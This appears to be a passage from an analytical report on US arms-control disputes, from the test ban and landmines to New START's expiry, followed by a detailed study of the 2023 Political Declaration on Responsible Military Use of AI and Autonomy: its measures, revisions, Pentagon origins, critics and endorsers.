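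The laboratories and the Pentagon won concessions in return, much as Laird and the Joint Chiefs had in 1972. Clinton promised to fund the laboratories well, keep the ability to resume testing, and withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for a critical warhead. When von Hippel arrived at the White House in 1993, Bell was already insisting on at least $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons program. By 2019 the program's spending was well above Cold War levels, although the number of operational warheads had fallen by about 80 percent. Von Hippel attributes only part of the increase to the bargain over testing.

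The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48 (Congressional Research Service, 2001). American officials still judge rivals by the zero-yield standard. In 2025, the National Institute for Public Policy quoted US government assessments that questioned whether China had kept to it.

### Landmines, 1997

The Pentagon won the argument over landmines. In March 1996 Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the United Nations, came back from Angola and wrote a confidential letter, later leaked, asking Clinton to work toward ending the use of antipersonnel mines "in our lifetimes". Fourteen retired officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded US forces in the Gulf War, publicly urged Clinton to lead a ban. But the policy announced that May changed little, according to Chester's *Influence and Outcome* (1999). The policy committed the United States to pursuing a global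 ban at some point, but reserved the right to use self-destructing mines anywhere and all types in Korea.

In the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-54*, issued in January 1997, Clinton chose to seek a ban on land mines through the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which can act only by consensus. Other governments moved faster in separate talks, which ended in Oslo in September. The United States asked them to exempt Korea and its own self-destructing mines, but they refused. Some State Department and White House officials thought staying out would do too much human and political harm, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* reported. The Pentagon argued that mines would slow a North Korean invasion until other weapons could stop it. Clinton decided he could not defy the united Joint Chiefs, according to Time's *No Clean Sweep for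 Mines*.

As compensation, Clinton ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives by 2003, or by 2006 for Korea (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997). The Arms Control Association reported that a 1998 letter from the national security adviser left Senator Patrick Leahy, a leading supporter of the ban, in no doubt that the United States would sign, but the country never did.

The best-documented advocates at State worked outside the arms-control bureaus. Albright was at the United Nations, and the head of the US delegation to the signing ceremony ran the South Asia bureau. He recalled in an interview with ADST that he told the other delegations the United States could not sign but would keep helping to clear mines and assist survivors. State's diplomats had to explain the decision abroad, even though some of their colleagues had opposed it.

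### Which disputes leave a record

These cases are a selective sample and probably exaggerate how often supporters of limits could mount a serious challenge. Outsiders usually learn about a dispute because it reached the president and produced a memo, someone leaked it, or a participant later wrote about it. Officials settle most disagreements at lower levels, and a proposal that an arms-control office never circulates leaves no dispute to record. Supporters of limits needed strong allies to press a dispute far enough for it to be recorded, and in 1993 and 1995 ACDA had the energy secretary's support.

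Leaks also bias the record, since people leak when they are losing and think outsiders will help. Von Hippel recalls that in the spring of 1993 most of the national-security bureaucracy had agreed to seek a test ban that allowed one-kiloton explosions. After a leak to the Washington Post, several senators wrote angrily to Clinton and the plan was dropped. Von Hippel never leaked anything, because the NSC staff could have used a leak as a reason to exclude his office from the policy process. Without the leak to the Post, or with a less sympathetic Congress, historians might know the one-kiloton plan only as the agreed position of the whole government.

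Von Hippel and Graham both campaigned for the test ban, so they may remember State as more timid than it was. The CIA and Nitze memos are better evidence because officials wrote them for colleagues before anyone knew the outcome, although such papers record officials' positions more reliably than their motives.

Studying only disputes also leaves out the times when the arms-control offices and the rest of State agreed. The National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* shows that in July 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and ACDA's director, Paul Warnke, jointly urged President Carter to seek a comprehensive test ban. In 1993 another secretary of state argued for more tests. According to the Archive, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw merit in a testing moratorium in the 1950s because it would improve America's image, while senior Pentagon officials wanted to test to stay ahead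 of the Soviets.

Neither department has a single view. The Joint Chiefs disagreed with Weinberger about which Soviet missiles to include in the zero option. Sofaer gave the Pentagon a legal argument that Shultz declined to act on. By 1995 even scientists at the weapons laboratories disagreed, with some wanting to keep testing and others wanting the well-funded projects that would replace it. A tally of which department wanted limits therefore mostly reflects what a few senior people thought at the time.

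### Arms-control officials against treaties, 2001 to 2020

Much less has been declassified for the years since 2001, but the arms-control leaders of that period stated their views openly. John Bolton, who became under secretary in May 2001, was deeply skeptical of treaties that he believed constrained the United States without stopping its adversaries.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Since 1995, diplomats in Geneva had been negotiating a protocol requiring governments to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and could expose secrets of American biodefense programs and companies. On the last day of a review conference that December, the US delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.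 Others shared Bolton's dislike of the draft. Under Clinton, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department had worried about intrusive inspections, and some supporters of verification also doubted that this protocol would work. But the State Department, which had been negotiating the protocol, now led the case against it and offered mainly national measures in its place.

Bolton also favored leaving the ABM Treaty, which put him closer to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld than to his own superior, Secretary of State Colin Powell. Rumsfeld wanted freedom to test and build missile defenses, while Powell was more interested in reaching an understanding with Russia first. President Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. Bolton did accept some limits. He negotiated the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which committed the United States and Russia to no more than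 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each by 2012 but had no verification rules of its own.

Bolton was President Trump's national security adviser when the United States decided to leave the INF Treaty, which had grown out of Perle's zero option. In 2014, the Obama administration had publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty by testing a banned cruise missile. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019 and left that August. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary at the time, defended the decision by arguing that only one side was complying. NATO allies agreed that Russia was in violation, so this exit had a stronger justification than a general dislike of treaties. Critics replied that leaving would free Russia to deploy the missile without legal constraint.

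The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 is a confidence-building measure that lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. In 2018 Defense Secretary James Mattis told a senator that staying in the treaty was in the national interest. The United States left two years later, citing Russian restrictions on flights, although European allies wanted it to stay. Ford, who was then carrying out the under secretary's duties, explained the decision to reporters. By then Mattis had gone and the next defense secretary, Mark Esper, supported leaving, so the Pentagon was no longer defending the treaty. The changes in position depended more on who was in charge than on which department they led.

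### The end of New START, 2026

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also provided for inspections and regular notifications about each side's forces. In 2021 the two countries extended it for five years, the maximum it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

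The next month DiNanno told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he would have opposed an extension even if one had been possible. In his view, the treaty belonged to an earlier security environment and had two main flaws: it did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, where the United States was at an "intolerable disadvantage", and it did not cover China at all. He said China had taken advantage of the legal limits on the United States and Russia to expand its arsenal at a historic pace, so the treaty had enabled the rise of a third nuclear rival.

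DiNanno did not reject arms control in principle. He told the senators that Trump wanted a world with fewer nuclear weapons, and that his staff were talking to other nuclear powers about a wider agreement. But he had promised to reassess American participation in "any agreement that constrains the United States or our interests". Every arms-control treaty constrains its members, so by that standard the main justification for a limit has to be its effect on other countries.

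Stewart's bureau made the fullest official case for the treaty two years before it expired. Stewart told Kimball and Giacomo that without a successor there would be "no guardrails in place", and that the biggest risk was an unconstrained nuclear arms race. US intelligence agencies believed that Russia had stayed within the treaty's caps through the end of 2023, even after suspending its participation. Stewart said American officials could not be as confident in their judgments without the verification procedures. The bureau had sent Moscow ideas for a new framework in September 2023, but Russia rejected them three months later because of US support for Ukraine.

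Defenders of the treaty can reply to DiNanno that New START did not limit shorter-range weapons on either side, so it did not stop the United States from building more of its own. China's arsenal was well under half the size of the American force that the treaty allowed, so it is hard to see how the cap gave China its opening. Even without a further extension, the central limits could have stayed in place for another year, because President Putin offered in September 2025 to observe them if the United States did the same. But that offer would not have restored inspections, and DiNanno is right that two-country limits become harder to defend as China's forces grow.

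Stewart and DiNanno were both political appointees, and Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's buildup were already well known when Stewart spoke. The official view changed between 2024 and 2026 more because the president changed than because of new information about the treaty. The shift is weak evidence of what the career staff who worked for both of them thought, and their advice on New START remains private.

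## What does the Political Declaration ask of states, and who wrote it?

The Political Declaration asks governments to test their military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the riskiest systems, and be ready to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. It bans no weapon and sets up no inspections. AVC published the first version on February 16, 2023, at the REAIM summit in The Hague, when no other government had publicly endorsed it. Governments have endorsed a revised version, which the United States released that November after negotiating the wording with other governments.

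### Ten measures and six promises

The November text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is two pages long in the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It describes AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. It describes autonomy as "a spectrum" that involves a system operating without further human intervention after someone activates it.

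The measures apply to "military AI capabilities", a term the declaration does not define. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, Steene and Jenks (2023) write that the term covers weapons, software that helps commanders decide, systems that combine intelligence data, and programs for payroll, recruiting and promotion. Of the two, only Shawn Steene, who works on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, helped develop the declaration. Chris Jenks is an Army legal adviser.

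The ten measures say that states should:

- **A:** make sure their armed forces adopt and implement the declaration's principles;
- **B:** take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI consistent with international law, and consider how AI could better protect civilians;
- **C:** have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications";
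- **D:** take proactive steps to minimize unintended bias;
- **E:** make sure relevant personnel exercise appropriate care;
- **F:** use methods, data and documentation that their own relevant defense personnel can understand and audit;
- **G:** train the people who use a system or approve its use, so that they know its limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much;
- **H:** give every system explicit, well-defined uses and engineer it for them;
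- **I:** test systems appropriately and rigorously throughout their lives, and check that those that keep learning have not lost critical safety features;
- **J:** put appropriate safeguards in place, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to deactivate a system.

In six follow-up commitments, endorsing states say they "will" implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation, and support other efforts toward responsible and lawful use. They will also keep talking to one another, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to other governments.

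Steene and Jenks stress that the declaration does not add to or change states' legal obligations, although "will" sounds firmer than "should". Some of its contents bind states anyway. Charlie Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, pointed out in Duke University's *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023) that several of the first version's "best practices" were already law. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, told Dunlap that the text described appropriate behavior accurately, but he worried about what states might conclude from the non-binding label.

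### What the qualifiers leave open

Six of the ten measures contain some form of the word "appropriate." Steene and Jenks justify the wording by the range of systems the declaration covers. Testing and safeguards should be stricter where a failure would do more harm, so payroll software needs less testing than a missile.

They defend the other qualifiers on practical grounds too. The text uses "minimize" because no one can eliminate unintended bias. It uses "unintended" because a military may want some bias, for example to promote more air-defense specialists. It refers to "relevant personnel" because different people develop, deploy and use a system.

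Each government decides for itself what is appropriate. The text does not define "high-consequence" or set a minimum standard for "rigorous" testing. Steene and Jenks say measure F is not meant to let anyone outside a country's defense establishment audit its systems. They also note that measure C covers development and deployment but not use, which they say other measures address. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee a weapon's development and its entry into service, but nothing requires them to approve an attack.

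The declaration also lacks most of what an arms-control treaty normally contains. It has no list of forbidden systems and no means of verification. Governments promise to release information, but the text sets no format or deadline and names no body to receive it. A government that endorses the declaration and then ignores it faces no penalty. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), Michael Klare warned that any state, including the United States, could endorse the principles and then "violate them with impunity". Klare was discussing the February version, but the November revision added no enforcement.

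Because the declaration is non-binding, Stewart's bureau could launch it without meeting the condition Stewart set for binding rules, a way to ensure compliance.

### An example: software that recognizes targets

Suppose an army wants software that examines drone video and marks objects it classifies as enemy tanks. An operator looks at the marks and decides whether to fire.

An army that followed the measures would have its lawyers review the software before it entered service (B). Because a wrong label could get civilians killed, the army would presumably treat the software as high-consequence and have senior officials oversee the project (C). Engineers would check whether it made more mistakes with certain landscapes or types of civilian vehicle, and correct what they could (D and E). They would keep records of the training images and design choices for the army's own auditors (F). Operators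 would learn when the software tends to fail and practice rejecting its suggestions (G).

The army would also write down what the software is for, such as finding tanks by daylight in open country (H). It would test the software under those conditions and keep checking it after updates (I). If the software began marking ambulances, someone would need a way to notice the error and turn the software off (J).

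Paul Dean, the second-ranking official in Stewart's bureau, explained the purpose of measure H in the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024). He said the United States did not want countries to buy an AI application and then use it for something it was not designed to do, because this could lead to mistakes and misinterpretation. So the army should not simply use its tank software to find fighters in a crowded city, but it could define that as a new use, then adapt and test the software before using it that way.

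The army could also field a version that chose and attacked targets by itself, because no measure requires a person to approve each strike. It would have to consider the weapon lawful and complete the reviews, training and tests. It could design the weapon to attack people, decide what error rate to accept, keep the test results secret and sell the system abroad. Another army could hold a ten-minute legal review and describe its compliance in the same words, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart.

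A military that buys AI without legal reviews, records or systematic tests would still have to do substantial work to meet the measures. Militaries that already have these procedures would have the least to do, and the United States had written most of the measures into Pentagon policy before it proposed them to other states.

### How the text changed between February and November

The first version contained twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces. The revision dropped one, on nuclear weapons, and moved another, on continued discussions, into the follow-up commitments. The other ten became measures A to J, with these main changes:

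| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | "Effective steps" so that forces "only" use AI lawfully | "Appropriate steps", without "only"; a new sentence on protecting civilians | Looser wording, one added aim |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence systems | Drops "all"; oversight must be effective and appropriate | Mixed |
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement principles | Armed forces adopt and implement the declaration's own principles | More uniform |
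| Human judgment | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care | Looser |
| Records and methods | Auditable | Transparent to and auditable by a state's own defense personnel | Firmer, but closed to outsiders |
| Training | Users understand a system's limits | Users also learn to resist automation bias | Firmer |
| Shutdown | States build in the ability to disengage or deactivate systems | States adopt appropriate safeguards, with this ability as an example | Looser |
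| Exports | Discussions cover how to apply the practices to exports | No mention | Removed |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control | No mention | Removed |

Depp (2024), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged the changes more favorably in the commentary *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*. Apart from the nuclear clause, Depp considered every change either an improvement or very minor. The additions on transparency and automation bias are improvements, but February's requirement to build in a way to deactivate a system became one example of a safeguard, which matters a good deal for AI that behaves unexpectedly.

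The revision moved the promise of continued discussions to the follow-up commitments and dropped only its reference to exports. Depp also writes that the revision abandoned the promise, which is incorrect.

It is harder to tell why the phrase about human judgment was dropped. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is the Pentagon's standard wording for autonomous weapons, and it is vague enough that governments that wanted a stronger rule and governments that wanted none could both have objected to it. Measure G still refers to "appropriate context-informed judgments", but only as an aim of training.

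The preamble to the February 2023 version of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* said that the use of AI in armed conflict must comply with international humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war. The November version tightened this by saying that all military use of AI must comply with applicable international law, which would include peacetime uses such as surveillance.

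The two published versions don't reveal who asked for the looser wording, though the softer shutdown measure also gives the US military more freedom.

### The missing nuclear clause

In February, the declaration called on states to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extended the clause beyond the launch order, so it could apply, for example, to software that analyzes warning data and alerts a president to an attack. This clause came closer than any other part of the declaration to prohibiting a use of AI.

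The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated the nuclear clause as a central part of the proposal. Depp (2023), in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, pointed out that the clause closely followed the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, the 2022 statement of US nuclear policy. Depp thought other countries should find it fairly easy to accept, since none had said they wanted AI to control nuclear launches.

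The provision on control of nuclear weapons was gone by November. Depp later explained that many of the signatories were reluctant to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. To a government that wants to abolish these weapons, a rule about who should control their use may imply that using them could be acceptable. Depp doesn't name the governments or say who described their objections, so this is a plausible outside account rather than an official one. Kahn (2024) notes the removal in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* but doesn't explain it.

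Dean's remarks to reporters in May 2024 fit Depp's explanation, although Dean did not discuss the deletion. He said the United States, Britain and France had publicly committed to leaving decisions on nuclear use to humans, and that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. By then, his bureau was pursuing the pledge among the nuclear powers.

Very similar wording appeared again in September 2024, at the next REAIM summit in Seoul. According to Fortune (2024), the non-binding blueprint adopted there called for human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign it. Nearly 100 countries took part in the summit, and few of them have nuclear weapons, so either not all states objected to such language or their objections depended on the document.

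That November, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* calls their statement an encouraging precedent but notes that it did not define how the commitment should work in practice. The statement was also narrower than the February clause because it covered only the decision, not the actions that inform it.

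Removing the clause meant that endorsing governments no longer promised one another anything about nuclear weapons. It did not change American policy, which the Nuclear Posture Review had already set. Kahn thought a separate pledge among the nuclear powers could be "an easy win". Depp wanted the United States to take it to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and then to India, Pakistan and Israel, but expected resistance from Russia. China and Russia had not endorsed the declaration, so the bureau lost little immediate influence over them by removing the clause, and it made the text easier for other states to accept.

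### The Pentagon documents behind the text

Most of the declaration came from policies the Pentagon had already written for itself. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes the February version as "internationalizing" texts by the Pentagon and NATO. Three Pentagon documents matter most.

The Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, on January 25, 2023, three weeks before the declaration appeared. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for policy on emerging military technology, explained the update in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). He said some people outside the Pentagon thought it was "building killer robots in the basement", while some inside thought the directive banned autonomous weapons. According to Horowitz, the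 directive "does not prohibit the development of any systems".

The directive requires a senior review of autonomous weapons, except for certain categories, such as weapons that defend a base against many missiles at once. Several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve a weapon before its development and again before forces receive it. Steene and Jenks give these reviews as an example of what measure C asks for. Horowitz called the Pentagon's process "a huge bureaucratic lift". The declaration asks other governments only for oversight that is effective and appropriate, which could be much less demanding.

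In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Steene and Jenks trace measure D to "equitable", under which the Pentagon promises "deliberate steps" to minimize unintended bias. The February declaration used the same phrase, but the November version used "proactive steps", as NATO's principles do. Depp took this change to mean that governments should address bias before it appears, but the drafters may simply have borrowed NATO's wording.

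The other principles also match measures in the declaration. "Responsible" corresponds to the care required by measure E, and "traceable" to the auditable methods in F. "Reliable" corresponds to the defined uses and testing in H and I, and "governable" to the ability to shut a system down in J. NATO's principles closely resemble the Pentagon's, which Horowitz told JBSA News, a military news site, was not a coincidence. NATO members had therefore largely accepted the declaration's ideas before endorsing it.

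The 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway turned the principles into plans for the department. Commenting on measure E, Steene and Jenks quote the Pathway's description of appropriate care, which includes considering risks from the start of a project while "enabling AI development at the pace the Department needs". Jenkins expressed a similar idea at The Hague when she called the American approach "responsible speed".

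So the declaration required little of American forces that Pentagon policy did not already require. It restrained the United States only weakly, because publicly accepting these procedures made them harder to change quietly. Depp also saw a benefit in announcing the norms before the weapons exist, so that developers don't treat them as an afterthought.

Dunlap thought even this went too far. He argued that the United States should not accept restrictions that international law does not require and that could keep commanders from exploiting AI on the battlefield. Depp answered that a weapon with unintended behavior or undue bias is not much use. Horowitz made the same point to CSIS, saying that nobody wants weapons that work more than the Pentagon does. This is a good defense against Dunlap, but it also means that most of the measures are things a competent military would want anyway.

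### Did Michael Horowitz write it?

*Rules of Engagement* (Krueger, 2025), a profile in the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine, reports that Horowitz wrote the declaration while on leave from the university to work at the Pentagon. Perry World House, the university institute that Horowitz directs, also has a page that makes this claim, but the page reprints the profile and so does not confirm it independently.

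Horowitz himself is more modest in the profile, saying that "one of the sources" was an article he had written at Perry World House with a former Penn undergraduate, though he doesn't name it. It may be *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021), since Lauren Kahn had studied at Penn. Another candidate is *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020), which proposed confidence-building measures for military AI.

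Steene and Jenks instead credit civilians and military officers in the Defense and State Departments, along with allies and partners, for the declaration and its endorsements. In January 2024 Horowitz himself called it a collaboration "throughout the U.S. government".

The accounts are compatible if Horowitz wrote or led the first draft and others revised it. "Wrote" is less likely to be accurate for the November text, which other governments helped revise. An alumni magazine has reason to emphasize a professor's part, and serving officials have reason to share the credit. But Steene took part in the work, and neither he nor Jenks had an obvious motive to exaggerate the role of a department they did not work for.

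The Pentagon probably supplied the main ideas and much of the language, and State published the text, presented it abroad and gathered support. Stewart told Breaking Defense (*US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push*, 2024) that the Pentagon's experience, gained over more than ten years, had been "invaluable". It is unclear how much of the wording came from Stewart's bureau and whether its officials asked for anything stricter.

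The Pentagon helped write these rules while trying to get more autonomous weapons into service, so the declaration is poor evidence that arms controllers imposed limits on a reluctant military. Horowitz's office also worked on Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and he described the program and the declaration as parts of the same commitment to responsible behavior. He told Krueger that his daily concern at the Pentagon was keeping the American military the best in the world and ready to deter China.

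### A declaration or a treaty?

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, attacked the declaration as soon as it appeared. Its government relations manager, Ousman Noor, called the text "toxic" and said it was meant to undermine efforts toward a treaty, according to Gizmodo's *Stop Killer Robot calls the Pentagon’s directive ‘the most backwards position’*. He urged governments to avoid it entirely.

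The treaty's supporters want rules that the declaration lacks. In a statement to UN talks in March 2023, Human Rights Watch (2023) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and on those that target people. Other weapons with some autonomy would have to stay under meaningful human control. Under these rules, the army in the earlier example could keep its tank software if an operator had meaningful control over each attack, but it could not field the version that targets people.

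Some evidence supports Noor's suspicion. The American Journal of International Law note reports that a clear majority of states in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons wanted a binding agreement, while the United States opposed one. The group works by consensus, so a few governments can block a treaty. Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association thought the American framework was a response to those talks.

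The Stop Killer Robots campaign also complained that the declaration was a step back from what the United States had already accepted at the UN. In May 2023, three months after the declaration's launch, the United States and six other countries sent the UN group draft articles that covered prohibited weapons. Their proposal relied on existing law and would not have created the new treaty the campaign wanted. But it shows that American officials were willing to write about prohibitions at the UN, even though the November declaration still had none.

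Defenders of the declaration reply that it covers much more than a weapons treaty would. Kahn points out that lethal autonomous weapons are only a fraction of military AI, which is also used for intelligence, planning and cybersecurity. A failure in any of these could mislead commanders or provoke another country. Rules on testing and training might help keep an adversary's warning software from mistaking an exercise for an attack, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not do.

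Kahn calls the declaration the most comprehensive confidence-building measure that a group of governments has agreed on for military AI. The declaration fits that description only loosely. Better testing may prevent accidents, but governments don't have to notify one another of anything, and their promise to release "appropriate information" is weak. The declaration also does less to keep rivals from misreading one another while China and Russia remain outside it. Kahn wrote the article at a Georgetown University research center, but she is Horowitz's former student and frequent coauthor, so her praise is not entirely independent.

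Defenders also argue that militaries will accept a declaration but not a ban. A War on the Rocks article argued that a treaty is unlikely because states are reluctant to give up AI applications with significant strategic value. Depp made a similar case in 2023, noting that the United States, Russia and China had stalled earlier efforts. Depp also argued that a declaration could adapt faster as the technology changed and might later become the basis for a treaty.

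This argument is partly circular when American officials use it. The United States helped to block the treaty, so it can't treat the deadlock as a neutral fact that justifies its own alternative. But campaigners still have to deal with the same opposition. The landmine ban showed that other governments can conclude a treaty without the United States, and that the United States can then decline to join.

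Endorsing the declaration doesn't prevent a government from supporting a treaty. In the November text, endorsing states promise to promote the measures "without prejudice to ongoing discussions" elsewhere. Support for a treaty seems to have grown since. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 80 states calling for negotiations in early 2023. By May 2025, the campaign's *Statement on Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025) put the number at more than 120. The declaration evidently did not stop governments from joining the treaty's supporters, although nobody can say how many more might have joined without it.

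It is unclear whether the declaration changes what militaries do. In CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, Kahn described the declaration's contents as "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to". Governments that already agree have little to change. Depp wrote in 2024 that talking only to such governments is "simply writing down an existing norm", and wanted the United States to persuade undecided ones. Kahn wanted a way to measure progress, which the declaration does not provide.

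Depp sought more endorsements partly for military advantage. Depp argued that the United States should give priority to countries where it hopes to base autonomous systems, such as the Philippines, because governments that consider these systems unsafe might refuse to work with them. The declaration is useful for this purpose even if it limits nothing, because it may reassure the countries that would host American weapons.

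## Who endorsed the declaration, and what did they do about it?

By late November 2024, 58 governments, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration. Most were American allies, and neither China nor Russia endorsed it. The endorsing states held one full meeting, in March 2024, and set up three working groups that appear to have published nothing. The United States stopped running the process in 2025 but has not publicly withdrawn its endorsement. There is little sign that endorsing the declaration led any military to do anything new.

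### Counting the endorsers

The United States had still announced no other endorser after eight months, when *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* appeared on October 30, 2023. In a speech in London two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris urged governments to join. Steene and Jenks put the number of endorsers announced that day at 32. Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* gives 31, which is consistent with 32 if it left out the United States.

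| Date | With the United States | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| November 1, 2023 | 32 | 31 |
| November 13, 2023 | 46 | 45 |
| November 22, 2023 | 47 | 46 |
| March 2024 | 54 | 53 |
| November 27, 2024 | 58 | 57 |
| March 2025 | 58 | 57 |

Later figures conflict for the same reason. On November 13 the State Department said the United States had joined 45 other states, for a total of 46. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), a Pentagon article, gives 47, so one more government had probably joined by then. In the spring of 2024 Dean told reporters "we and now 54 partners", which would make 55, but later in the same briefing he referred to a group of 54. Breaking Defense also reached 54, counting 53 governments besides the United States. Krueger took the figure of 58 from the State Department's website, and American diplomats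 gave the UN the same total for March 2025.

The first endorsements came with the revised text. Its softer wording may have persuaded some endorsers, or American officials may have waited for a final text before announcing any endorsements.

Growth then slowed. Fourteen governments joined in the twelve days after November 1, eight in the next four months, and four in the eight months after that. The slowdown began well before President Trump returned to office. It presumably happened because the most willing governments had joined immediately.

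### Mostly allies

The State Department's announcement of November 13 lists the 45 other governments. Thirty-six are European, counting Türkiye, Cyprus, Armenia and Georgia. The rest are Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea in Asia and the Pacific; Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco in Africa; and Canada, the only country from the Americas besides the United States. By the following March, Bahrain had also joined and, according to Depp, so had the Dominican Republic. Dean said that the endorsers included members of every UN regional group.

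Twenty-eight of the first 45 states to endorse the declaration belonged to NATO, and Sweden joined the alliance four months later. Australia, Japan and South Korea have their own defense treaties with the United States, so about seven in ten of the 45 were treaty allies or soon would be. Norway and Poland were the only NATO members missing from the first list.

The endorsers' military AI varies widely. The South China Morning Post named ten of them as leaders in AI development, including Britain, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Iceland, by contrast, has no standing army. Libya was divided between rival administrations with their own forces, so it is unclear whose soldiers its endorsement covered.

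Dean presented this variety as deliberate. When a journalist asked how the United States chose which Indo-Pacific countries to approach first, he gave no criteria and said Washington wanted a broad group from different regions and economies. That is a reasonable way to build a norm, but governments with little military AI gave up almost nothing by signing.

Krueger notes that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were missing from the November 2024 list of endorsers. In March 2024, TheBlaze also named Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and Israel as absent. The declaration's measures on testing and shutdown would help the United States most if adopted by militaries that might face American forces in a crisis, but none of its main rivals had accepted them.

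### When Israel and Ukraine joined

Israel and Ukraine, which both have recent experience with AI in combat, have endorsed the declaration, though accounts differ on this. Neither country is on the official list of November 13, 2023.

Ukraine's defense ministry said in March 2024 that 46 countries, including Ukraine, had signed the declaration the year before, according to Rubryka's *Ukraine dominates battlefield technology development and testing on global stage* (2024). That number matches the November 13 total, but the official list from that day does not include Ukraine. Ukraine may have joined in the last weeks of 2023, or the ministry may have mistakenly counted Ukraine in an older total. Ukraine's deputy defense minister spoke at the endorsing states' meeting that March, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine among world leaders in battlefield tech development, testing*, but observers also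 attended, so this does not prove that Ukraine had endorsed the declaration by then. The State Department's list included Ukraine by November 2024, and Ukraine told the UN in 2025 that it was an endorsing state.

Israel was not yet on the department's list of endorsers in March 2024 but was by November 27, which makes it one of the last four governments to endorse. Israel wrote in its 2025 submission to the UN that it had "recently endorsed" the declaration.

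### One meeting and three working groups

The first plenary, a meeting open to all the endorsing states, took place near Washington on March 19 and 20, 2024. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 161 people from 60 countries attended. Forty-six of the countries were endorsers, including the United States, and 14 were observers. The other eight endorsing states did not send anyone.

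The State Department and the Pentagon co-hosted the meeting. Stewart gave the opening speech, and Madeline Mortelmans, an acting assistant secretary of defense, gave the closing one. Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon. Matthew Kuan Johnson walked the delegates through the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide he designed for applying ethical principles to a project. Mortelmans told Breaking Defense that both departments wanted the declaration to be more than "a piece of paper", and that the declaration was about what states do.

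The delegates divided nine of the ten measures among three working groups:

- **Assurance**, led by the United States and Bahrain, covered how to define a system's uses, test it rigorously and build in safeguards such as a way to shut it down.
- **Accountability**, led by Canada and Portugal, covered training, documentation that a military can audit, and the care that personnel should take.
- **Oversight**, led by Austria without a partner, covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

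Mortelmans said the United States chose the technical group because it had the most to offer there. The choice also gave the country with the most advanced military AI a leading part in deciding what "rigorous" testing should mean. Austria's role shows that an endorser could still seek stronger rules, since it also sponsored the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

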